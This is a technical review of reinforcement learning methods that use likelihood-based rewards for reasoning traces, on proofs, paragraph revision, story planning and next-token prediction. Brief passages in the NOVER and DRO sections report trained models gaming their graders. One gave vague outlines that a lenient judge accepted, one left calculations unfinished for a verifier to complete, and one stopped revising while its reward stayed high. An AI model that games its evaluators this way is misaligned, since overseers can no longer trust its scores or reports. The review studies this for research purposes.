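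Longer traces can have higher rewards across all questions but lower rewards within each question, because some questions have both longer traces and more predictable proofs. Suppose that traces of 100 and 200 tokens for one theorem give its proof log-probabilities of −300 and −310, and that traces of 300 and 400 tokens for another give −200 and −210. Over all four traces, the longer ones tend to have higher rewards. But the trainer compares only traces for the same theorem, and for each theorem the shorter trace has the higher reward.

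The same measurement on MATH fits what happened in training with short answers. With log-probabilities, the correlation within questions was also negative, and traces became shorter early in training before recovering. With probabilities, the correlation was slightly positive, and traces did not shorten early in training.

A negative correlation alone doesn't show that cutting a trace would help, because a model may write more when it is struggling. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern with checked answers. Choosing the shortest of several responses to a mathematics question improved accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average over choosing at random. Those models still needed to reason to solve the problems. On proofs, the score was better without any trace, which is more direct evidence that the traces did harm.

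Trace collapse can also occur without likelihood rewards. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) trained models to make subjective judgements. A model that answered directly improved faster than one that reasoned first, and after about 70 steps the reasoning model's responses became much shorter. This collapse occurred in Qwen2.5, but Mistral-7B consistently gained from reasoning. So a model seems likely to drop its trace whenever reasoning hurts performance early in training, whatever the source of the reward.

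### Attempts to keep the trace

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model and so favours traces of roughly the original length. A strong enough penalty preserved the traces, but the reference answers became less likely than they did without the penalty.

Another remedy penalized short traces directly. For a trace of |z| tokens, the program added

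r · min( |z| − l₀, 0 )

to the reward, where l₀ is the minimum length and r is the cost of each missing token. They tried minimum lengths of 100, 150, 300 and 500 tokens. To set r, they took the increase in reward over the first 40 steps of the original run and divided it by the number of tokens the trace had lost. If the reward had risen by 20 while the trace lost 400 tokens, each missing token would cost 0.05, so a 9-token trace with a minimum of 300 would lose 14.55. This roughly cancels what the policy gained by shortening its traces.

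The traces stayed longer, but the likelihood of the reference answers was again lower, and higher minimum lengths reduced it further. This length penalty rewards the model for writing more tokens, whether or not they help with the proof.

The third remedy, a warm start, addressed the models' unfamiliarity with traces. The researchers had the untrained Llama model write traces, then fine-tuned it to produce the reference proof after them. Only the proof's tokens contributed to the update, so this step did not teach the model to write better traces. They then trained this model with the log-probability rewards and JEPO.

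Trace length still fell, but it settled at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of 5. The likelihood of the proofs stayed close to what SFT achieved, and didn't exceed it when SFT had the same amount of computation. The warm start therefore removed much of the harm from having a trace, but didn't make the trace useful. Unfamiliarity explains why the policy stopped producing long traces so quickly, but not why the traces that remained didn't improve the results.

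### Two explanations for traces that don't help

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that credit assignment is harder in long traces, because it is difficult to tell which tokens made a difference. If so, short traces would do better at first, and long ones would catch up only after much more training.

Longer traces may also weaken the reward itself. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured likelihood rewards on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. As traces got longer, the rewards for traces ending in right and wrong answers moved closer together, and the rewards within each group varied less. Longer traces would then give the trainer a smaller signal as well as more noise.

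They also offer a theoretical argument. For a trace z₁ of n + s tokens and a trace z₂ of n tokens, they write the difference between the log-probability rewards as

log π(y* | x, z₁) − log π(y* | x, z₂) = (Wₙ − Wₙ₊ₛ) + (ρ₁ − ρ₂)

Wₙ is the model's average uncertainty about the next tokens after n tokens of text, taken over a stretch as long as the answer. It depends on the trace's length but not its content, which affects only ρ. Kao and colleagues prove that the difference in Wₙ between traces is small for nearly all lengths in a long enough range, provided that the average uncertainty per token eventually stops rising. But they assume that the difference in ρ shrinks too. If the traces have the same length, the difference in Wₙ is zero, so the assumption is the same as the conclusion. Their measurements are better evidence than the proof, but they come from benchmarks with short answers.

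Trace length can't be the whole explanation for the collapse on proofs. Before training, Qwen's traces averaged 222 tokens on MATH and 226 on NuminaProof. With the log-probability reward and four traces per question, they grew to 327 tokens on MATH and collapsed to 5 on proofs. The MATH runs had a weak KL penalty that the proof runs lacked, which may have helped the traces recover, but a difference this large suggests the long answer matters too. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also object that the credit-assignment hypothesis doesn't explain why, on short answers, traces got shorter with the log-probability reward but not with the probability reward. They add that if long traces only needed time to improve, the length penalty should have helped.

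Their second hypothesis is that the model reasons inside the network while it writes a long answer. Every new token requires another run of the network, so a proof of several hundred tokens lets the model do plenty of computation that never appears as text. An answer like "60" is only a token or two long, so the reasoning has to come before it. They cite a survey of evidence for hidden reasoning in language models but didn't look for it in their own models. They propose training on datasets with gradually longer answers to see whether traces stop helping beyond some length.

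A simpler reason may be the way the program scores a proof. The model predicts each token given the correct proof up to that point. Suppose the theorem is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A good trace might work out that the proof should use induction, which helps the model predict the opening words, "We use induction on n". But once those words are in the context, they give the method even without the trace, and each later line of the proof adds more of the reasoning, so the trace can only help with what the proof hasn't yet revealed.

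A comparison in the same study supports this. With the probability reward, Llama still wrote 470-token traces on proofs. Averaging the proof's probability over 32 of those traces instead of using one changed the log-probability per token only from −1.2859 to −1.2850. On MATH, the same change raised it from −1.97 to −1.32. The per-token probability therefore depended heavily on the trace for short answers, but very little for proofs.

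### JEPO's results on proofs

If credit assignment is the main problem, much longer training should eventually make traces useful. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models with JEPO on proofs from the same Numina collection. After cleaning, they had 58,088 proofs and used 90% for training and the rest for testing. Each update used 128 theorems for the 8B model and 64 for the 70B model, with four traces per theorem. They gave the answer term a weight of about 1.

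The comparison runs used SFT on the same proofs without traces. At both sizes, JEPO gave the test proofs a higher likelihood than SFT after the same number of passes through the data, and it levelled off higher. Tang and colleagues plot these results but don't state the size of the gap. Their plots leave out the start of training, when the likelihood rose steeply in every run. They attribute this rise to the models learning the format.

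Kwiatkowski and colleagues also ran JEPO on proofs. It beat SFT by only 0.002 per token with Llama and trailed it by 0.005 with Qwen. They think training time is the main reason their results differ from Tang's, because Tang's team trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang's models were also larger, at 8 and 70 billion parameters compared with 3 billion, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

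The two teams also differed in how they compared their methods with SFT. Tang's team matched the number of passes through the data, which favours JEPO because writing four traces for every proof takes far more computation than SFT. Kwiatkowski's team matched computation in its warm-start experiment and found no advantage over SFT. Still, if SFT really had levelled off in Tang's runs, more computation would not have let it catch up with JEPO.

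Most of JEPO's improvement on proofs seems to depend on the answer term. When Tang and colleagues reduced its weight to 0.01 for the 70B model, the likelihood improved much more slowly. Without the term, the likelihood also appeared to level off at a lower value. On MATH, by contrast, small weights had worked best. They suggest that a trace for a short problem usually contains the whole solution, so the answer follows easily, whereas a trace for a proof is more like an outline and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

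They also found that JEPO failed on proofs if they divided the log-probability by the proof's length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did the same with the plain log-probability reward and lost very little. Llama scored −1.118 with the division and −1.112 without it. The two results are compatible because JEPO averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose a 300-token proof has average per-token log-probabilities of −1.10, −1.11, −1.12 and −1.13 under four traces.

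| Average log-probability per token | Log-probability of the whole proof | Plain advantage | JEPO share | JEPO share after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | −330 | 6 | 0.950 | 0.254 |
| −1.11 | −333 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.251 |
| −1.12 | −336 | −2 | 0.002 | 0.249 |
| −1.13 | −339 | −6 | 0.0001 | 0.246 |

The shares are the traces' weights in JEPO's answer term. For a long proof, the best trace gets nearly all the weight, even though it is better by only 0.01 per token. Dividing by length makes the weights almost equal, so the best trace no longer dominates. With the plain reward, dividing by length only scales every advantage for a given proof by the same factor, so the traces keep their order and relative spacing.

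JEPO's lead over SFT is therefore the best evidence so far that traces can help with proofs, but it doesn't establish that they do. Tang and colleagues don't report how long the traces were at the end of training. Training on the same proof after many different traces may also reduce memorization, which could raise the likelihood of unseen proofs even if the traces contained nothing useful. Scoring the test proofs under the trained policy with and without its traces would help separate this effect from any benefit of the traces' content.

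### What the likelihood of one proof measures

Neither team graded proofs written by the trained models. Tang and colleagues explain that long answers are hard to assess even for the most advanced models. So all the results on proofs measure how well a model predicts one particular proof, though a theorem can have many good ones. A model that tends to write direct proofs will give a reference proof by induction a low likelihood, even if its own proof would be perfect.

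The likelihood also depends more on style than on logic. Suppose the correctness of a 300-token proof depends on one token, such as the direction of an inequality. A model that can work out the step gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and one that can't gives it 0.01. This changes the log-probability of the whole proof by 4.5, or 0.015 per token. SFT raised Llama's log-probability by 0.174 per token, more than ten times as much, and some of that must have come from learning how these proofs are usually worded and laid out.

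Results on problems with checkable answers show that either likelihood or accuracy can improve without the other. On MATH, SFT without traces greatly improved the likelihood of the reference answers but made Llama slightly less accurate. On the partly checkable Numina problems, Tang and colleagues found that training with checked answers improved accuracy on the test problems but not the likelihood of their reference answers, while JEPO improved both. The checker accepts many forms of a correct answer, so a policy can get better at solving problems without making the reference wording likelier.

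The Numina experiment also tested imitation of longer text in a setting where accuracy could be measured. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model on the dataset's worked solutions and graded its final answers with the algebra program, backed up by a majority vote of five verdicts from another 70B model. Accuracy fell at first as the model unlearned its usual step-by-step format, then improved, but stayed below that of JEPO and of training with checked answers. On proofs, the log-probability reward ended up equivalent to SFT, and a similar weakness could go unnoticed because likelihood was the only score.

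## Methods built for free-form answers and ordinary text

On proofs, the log-probability reward mostly taught models to imitate the references, and the traces nearly disappeared. Other researchers have changed the reward so that it can still identify good reasoning when the reference is a paragraph, an essay or a chapter. They face two problems. Most words in a long answer can be predicted from the words before them, so the few that depend on the trace hardly affect the total log-probability. The reference is also only one of many good answers, and some of the others may have a completely different structure.

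### How predictable tokens hide the useful ones

In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a model revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. They sampled 16 responses to one request and ranked them by hand. In one reasoning trace, the model worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph to match, while in another it gave up. The reference's summed log-probability was higher after the trace in which the model gave up, mainly because the better trace made one token, the section number "2", less likely. Only a few of the reference's tokens varied much in probability from trace to trace.

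Their analysis shows how this gets worse with length. Suppose one of the answer's t tokens depends on the reasoning, and a good trace raises its probability by δ. The other tokens' probabilities vary between traces for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of σ₀. In the mean token probability, the useful difference is δ/t and the noise is about σ₀/√t, if the tokens vary independently. The ratio of signal to noise is

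(δ/t) / (σ₀/√t) = δ / (σ₀·√t)

With δ = 0.3 and σ₀ = 0.05, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.6 for a 100-token answer and 0.3 for a 400-token answer. If the noise in different tokens is positively correlated, it no longer averages out, and the ratio falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. With a correlation of 0.1, the ratio is 0.18 for 100 tokens and 0.05 for 400. Using the sum instead of the mean doesn't help, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor.

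Xu and colleagues inspected answers from their datasets and estimated that typically only 2% to 3% of the tokens depended on the reasoning. In answers about legal contracts, the share was often below 1%.

### Weighting tokens by how much they vary

Their solution is to give more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between traces for the same question. The reward, called R3, is a weighted average:

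r_i = Σ_j w_j · clip( π(y*_j | x, z_i, y*_<j), 0.05, 0.85 ), with w_j = exp(ω·σ_j) / Σ_k exp(ω·σ_k)

Here σ_j is the standard deviation of token j's probability over the sampled traces, and ω controls how strongly the weights favour tokens whose probability varies more. With ω = 0, all tokens count equally. The clipping limits are approximate and remove small changes in the probabilities of tokens that are almost certain, or that are unlikely only because the reference has a different style.

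The formula limits how much the weights can differ. A probability's standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, and Xu and colleagues set ω between 1 and 2, so the token whose probability varies most gets at most about e (2.7) times the weight of one whose probability is constant. If 2% of the tokens depend on the reasoning, their share of the total weight rises to about 5% at most. Even with ω at 4, the share would be only about 13%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that values above 4 concentrate the reward on a tiny set of tokens. An illustration in the same paper uses log-probabilities, which vary over a much wider range, so the actual weights may differ more than the formula implies.

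Direct Reasoning Optimization (DRO), the full method, adds two ways of rejecting training data. The first, a filter run before training, keeps mainly the questions whose most variable tokens vary a lot. It kept 18% of the paragraph-revision questions. The second is a set of rubric gates, for which the starting model reads the reference answer, writes up to ten yes-or-no requirements, and judges the policy's answers against them. The trainer skips a group of responses unless every requirement is met by at least one response and each response in the top quarter by R3 meets at least 60% of the requirements.

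Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on three datasets with long answers: ParaRev (paragraph revision), RaR-Medicine (medical questions) and ContractNLI (checking 17 statements against a contract). For FinQA, which has short numerical answers, they used a 7B model. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of comparisons in which OpenAI's o4-mini preferred the trained model to the untrained one. ContractNLI is scored by macro-F1, an average over the three possible labels, and FinQA by accuracy.

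| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Rubric score from a judge model | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 | – |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with rubric gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| Full DRO | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

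A run on FinQA with checked answers scored 69.0, only slightly above full DRO. The paper labels the log-probability row "VeriFree", but VeriFree uses the plain probability and an answer term, so the row is weak evidence about that method.

On ParaRev, full DRO beats the mean token probability by 9.4 points. More than half of this gain comes from the rubric gates (3.8 points) and the filter (2.1), which decide which groups to train on. The token weights account for 2.7 points and clipping for 0.8. The weights also sped up training, since R3 matched the mean token probability's best result after 96 steps instead of 288.

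The gates also prevented a failure specific to revision, in which the policy sometimes stopped changing the paragraph while its reward stayed high. Even when every response in a group is useless, the group still has a best and a worst trace, and GRPO turns the difference between them into full-sized advantages. Adding the rubric score to R3 as a second reward didn't prevent the failure, and this version scored only 54.6 on ParaRev.

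Unlike on proofs, the traces did not collapse. On ParaRev, responses grew from about 900 tokens to 1,900, including the answer. The traces may have been useful from the start because Qwen3-14B, unlike the small models in the proof experiments, had already learned to reason before this training.

### Planning the next chapter of a book

A novel's next chapter is an even harder reference to predict, because so much of it is the author's free choice. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, divide the work between two copies of a model. The policy reads information about the story, reasons about it and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then writes the chapter from the same information and the plan. The reward, VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement), measures how much the plan a helps the frozen copy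 predict the real chapter y*:

I = 100 · ( 1 − PPL(y* | x, a) / PPL(y* | x) )

PPL is the perplexity per token, so I is the percentage by which the plan lowers it. The reward is 0 if I is below 0.05, 0.5 if I is at least 0.05 but below 1, 0.9 if I is at least 1 but below 2, and 1 if I is 2 or more.

These thresholds are low because a plan changes the average token's probability very little. Lowering perplexity by 2% raises the log-probability by about 0.02 per token, or about 40 over a 2,000-token chapter. Before training, the 7B model's plans made the real chapter slightly harder to predict, with an average I of −0.06.

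If the reward were the raw value of I, the perplexity without a plan would cancel out of GRPO's advantages, as the no-reasoning score does in RLPR. But the thresholds on I make that perplexity affect the advantages. If every plan for a chapter scores below 0.05, for example, the policy learns nothing from that chapter.

The data came from 30 books published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that the models had already been trained on them. Gurung and Lapata used 22 books for training, four for validation and four for testing, which gave 1,004 training chapters. The story information included a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of earlier chapters, character descriptions, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The policy therefore had a rough outline of what would happen and had to work out the details.

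They asked people who work in creative writing to compare pairs of chapters, with 20 pairs for each comparison between two methods and one judgement per pair. The estimated chance that a reader would prefer the trained 7B policy's chapter overall was 76.5% against chapters written without a plan, 64.7% against chapters from an untrained planner, and 90.0% against a model fine-tuned on the real chapters. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline because it had overfitted and often repeated itself.

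The comparison with the untrained planner best isolates the effect of the reward, but its result is uncertain. The 64.7% preference corresponds to 11 wins out of 17, excluding ties, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about one time in six. Readers still almost always preferred the real chapter to any model's. Across 60 judgements, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with human preference, so the reward tracks quality only weakly.

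Part of the reward may also come from generic remarks that suit any novel, so *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) penalizes plans that raise the likelihood of a random chapter from another book. A remark like "the chapter is interesting" helps predict the correct chapter and the random one about equally, while a specific plot detail should help only with the correct one.

### Ranking traces by perplexity

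*NOVER* (2025) applies a perplexity reward to a wider range of tasks, from science questions to translation and stories. Its developers drop the comparison with the answer's perplexity without a trace, noting that GRPO's normalization already does much the same. The formula is

P(z) = exp( −log π_p(y* | x, z) / ( |y*| · N ) ), with N = 1 + log |z|

where |y*| and |z| are the lengths of the answer and the trace in tokens. The scorer π_p is a slowly updated copy of the policy, which moves a tenth of the way towards it every 100 steps.

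The factor N is meant to correct a bias related to trace length, but it strongly favours long traces. N is 5.6 for a 100-token trace and 6.3 for a 200-token trace, so the longer trace can have an average negative log-probability up to 12% higher and still get the lower perplexity. In VR-CLI, by comparison, the difference between a useless plan and a plan with the full reward is about 0.02 per token. With long answers, the ranking may depend more on trace length than on how well the trace predicts the reference.

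NOVER then keeps only the order of the perplexities. For questions with one correct answer, the best trace in the group gets 1 and the rest get 0. For open-ended tasks, the rewards are evenly spaced, so eight traces get 1, 7/8, 6/8 and so on. This stops outliers from distorting the advantages, but a meaningless difference between two traces counts as much as a large one. A second reward, for efficiency, is the share of the other traces in the group that are both longer and worse than the one being scored. Both rewards are zero if the response breaks the required format.

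Without the efficiency reward and the updates to the scorer, responses grew into long, garbled text in some runs, and traces shrank to a few tokens in others. The length bonus in N may have contributed to the first failure. The full method trained stably for more than 200,000 steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models on at most about 4,000 examples per dataset. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the open-ended answers. The table gives the percentage of the 7B model's answers marked correct, with an average over seven datasets.

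| Model | Natural Reasoning | Story writing | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked to reason | 31.2 | 33.5 | 1.6 | 34.6 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 27.5 | 37.9 | 23.3 | 38.9 |
| NOVER | 38.2 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.9 | 67.7 | 23.5 | 46.4 |

NOVER clearly beat SFT on the same data. But the ordinary instruction-tuned model did almost as well as NOVER on average, and much better on stories, the most open-ended task.

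On WebInstruct questions, NOVER reached 36.6%, compared with 30.0% for training with the verifier model made for that dataset and 3.8% for training with Gemini as a lenient judge. With Gemini, the policy learned to give vague outlines, which Gemini accepted. With the trained verifier, it learned to leave calculations unfinished, and the verifier completed them and marked them correct. The verifier run barely improved on the base model's 29.2%. Training with a verifier of this kind worked well in the VeriFree experiments, so the comparison may make verifiers look worse than they are.

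SFT did better than NOVER on one test, FANToM. Some of its questions rest on a false premise, such as what a character thought of a conversation she didn't hear, and the model should say that it can't answer. The 7B model scored 29.7% with SFT and 23.4% with NOVER. Like RLPR, NOVER has no answer term, so it never directly trains the policy to write a refusal.

### When a good answer has a different structure

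None of these rewards solves the second problem, that a good answer may not resemble the reference. Suppose someone asks why the lower leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow and what to do. The 200-token reference first recommends a nitrogen fertilizer and then explains that the plant lacks nitrogen. In one trace, the model reaches the same diagnosis and plans to give the remedy first. In another, it reaches the same diagnosis but plans to explain the cause before giving the remedy, which is just as good. In a third, it wrongly diagnoses a lack of water and plans to give the remedy first.

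In this invented example, 190 of the reference's tokens have a probability of 0.8 after every trace. Six tokens depend on the order of the answer, and four depend on the diagnosis. For VR-CLI, those ten tokens have a probability of 0.4 without a trace. The NOVER row assumes that the traces are equally long and gives only the rank reward.

| | Right cause, remedy first | Right cause, explanation first | Wrong cause, remedy first |
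|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each order token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability of each diagnosis token | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean token probability | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.785 |
| R3 with ω = 2 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| Log-probability | −45.4 | −57.1 | −51.0 |
| NOVER | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| VR-CLI | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every reward ranks the answer with the wrong diagnosis above the answer with the correct diagnosis but a different structure. R3 can't prevent this, because it gives more weight to tokens that vary between traces, whether they vary in content or presentation, and the order tokens vary exactly as much as the diagnosis tokens. DRO's rubric gates don't change the ranking either, because they accept or reject the whole group. This group passes if its best answer meets the requirements.

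The NOVER ranking would change if the second trace were much longer. If the third trace had 200 tokens, the second would rank above it at about 430 tokens, even though the extra length has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues suggest averaging R3 over several reference answers, which would help if the references had different structures, but they haven't tested this. NOVER uses a more radical method for stories, called inverse incentive training. The policy writes a story followed by an assessment of it, and the reference is a set of guidelines for a good story instead of an example. The story takes the place of the trace, so the reward depends on how likely the guidelines are given the story. In 100 examples, people preferred the resulting stories on all six criteria. The 7B model's score rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, which is still below the ordinary instruction-tuned model's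 67.7%.

### Better answers or closer imitations

A model can score better either because its answers are better or because they are more like the reference. DRO's results show that copying the reference's wording isn't enough to make answers better. Xu and colleagues measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On ParaRev, a policy rewarded directly for this overlap raised it from 56.4 to 77.2, but its revisions won 40.8% of comparisons with the untrained model. The DRO model's revisions had an overlap of 61.7 and won 63.7%. Revisions from a model trained with SFT on the references won 43.1%.

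However, the ParaRev judge is instructed to choose the candidate that better reflects the changes in the reference and avoids changes that aren't in it. A revision that answers the reviewers in another way would therefore do badly.

In the same paper, revisions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, fewer than DRO's 63.7%. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with DRO had probably learned what kinds of change the human authors in this dataset tend to make, rather than become better than Claude at revising papers. When Claude's revisions replaced the human ones as training references, DRO won 57.4%.

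Xu and colleagues used HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions that doesn't rely on the training dataset's references, to test the models trained on RaR-Medicine. The 14B model improved from 48.7 to 49.3, and a 4B model from 42.8 to 44.9. These gains are small, although the larger model had less room to improve.

The readers in Gurung and Lapata's study give the most direct evidence about quality, because they compared chapters without seeing the real one. The trained planner's chapters were no closer in wording to the real chapters than the untrained planner's, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.11 for both, so if the readers' preference is real, closer wording doesn't explain it. Each comparison used only 20 pairs, which is a small sample, but even many more pairs judged by a model that sees the reference would not show whether chapters are better or just closer to the reference.

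### Text without questions

Every token in ordinary text can serve as a reference answer to the text before it, even though the text has no marked questions or answers. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) used this to teach a model to reason from varied web text. According to *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), the model writes a short thought after each token, between learned start and end markers, and learns to write thoughts that improve its predictions of later tokens. Fast Quiet-STaR then trains the model in stages until it predicts text without writing any thoughts.

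*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on an exact match instead of a likelihood. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons, and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. If the text continues "size and decreases", then "size" and "size and" both receive 1, but "si" receives 0.

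Dong and colleagues chose this because they believe a reward for helpful thoughts, as in Quiet-STaR, leads the model to repeat the target token in its thought. But a model that can't see the next token can include it in a thought only by predicting it. As with short answers, the more realistic risk is that the thought lists many candidates, which a log-probability reward favours far more than a match reward does.

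They trained a 14B model that could already reason, using 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. They first used a smaller model to remove tokens that were easy to predict. Before this training, the model got at least one of eight predictions right for only 8.5% to 19% of tokens, depending on the prompt, so most groups of eight contained no correct prediction to learn from. On the easiest of three test sets, training raised accuracy from 3.3% to 45.1%, compared with 41.6% when the original model chose the most likely next token without reasoning. Scores on other tests also improved, including a rise from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro.

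Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, return to a likelihood reward. RLP, developed at NVIDIA, compares the log-probability of the actual next token after a thought with its log-probability without one:

r(z) = log π(x_t | x_<t, z) − log π̄(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text before it, and π̄ is a slowly updated copy of the policy. Training includes neither the ordinary next-token objective nor an answer term, so only the thoughts' tokens contribute to the update.

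The score from π̄ is the same for every thought at a given point in the text, so it cancels out of the advantages, as an unclipped no-reasoning score does. The update would therefore be the same with any other π̄, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that π̄ has to lag slightly behind the policy to provide a useful comparison and discourage reward hacking. The cancellation also means that RLP doesn't train the model to think only where thinking helps. If every thought makes the next token less likely, the least harmful one still gets a positive advantage.

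Scoring one token at a time avoids the dilution that affects long answers. Most tokens are still predictable, but different thoughts then earn nearly equal rewards, and the updates are small because RLP doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Structure is also less of a problem. In the tomato example, a trace written before the whole answer has to predict the order. In RLP, the model writes a new thought at each scored token, with the preceding text as input, and that text shows whether the remedy came first. RLP needs a lot of computation, however, because it generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each for a single token of text. In their experiments, Hatamizadeh and colleagues scored only one random token per document.

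"RLP: Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective" trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on a billion tokens from academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web data, and compared it with a copy that continued ordinary pre-training on the same tokens. Both models and the original then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checked answers. The paper also applied RLP to an almost fully trained checkpoint of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks, so they don't depend on similarity to the training text.

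| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary pre-training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, original | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

RLP's lead over the original model shrank after later training, from 5.7 points to 3.2 for Qwen and from 18.5 to 2.8 for Nemotron. Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound, which their table contradicts. Later training would apparently have taught these models much of what RLP did. On science questions with sampled answers, the Nemotron model trained with RLP even finished slightly behind, at 64.8 compared with 66.9. Still, an overall lead of about three points in both models suggests that some of the benefit lasts.

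RLP's extra computation doesn't explain the whole improvement. In a separate experiment, Qwen scored 43.4 after RLP on 170 million tokens and 38.0 after ordinary pre-training on 6 billion tokens, which used the same amount of computation.

RLP also did better than Dong's exact-match reward. With equal computation and the same number of scored tokens, Qwen averaged 42.9 with RLP and 35.7 with exact matching. This is probably because a small base model rarely predicts a difficult token exactly, so most of its exact-match rewards are zero. Dong and colleagues started from a much stronger model, so the result may not hold for that model.

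It is less clear how much the models learned from the text itself. RLP raised Qwen's average from 34.2 to between 41.4 and 43.4 with each of six training corpora, which included competition problems, academic papers and web pages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues see this as evidence that the method works on any kind of text. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that practice at writing long thoughts brings out abilities the model already has. The length of the thoughts mattered, since the average was 42.2 with a limit of 2,048 tokens but only 11.5 with a limit of 64, far below the model's score before RLP. Some Qwen models have improved even with random rewards, and the main experiments include no random-reward run for comparison.
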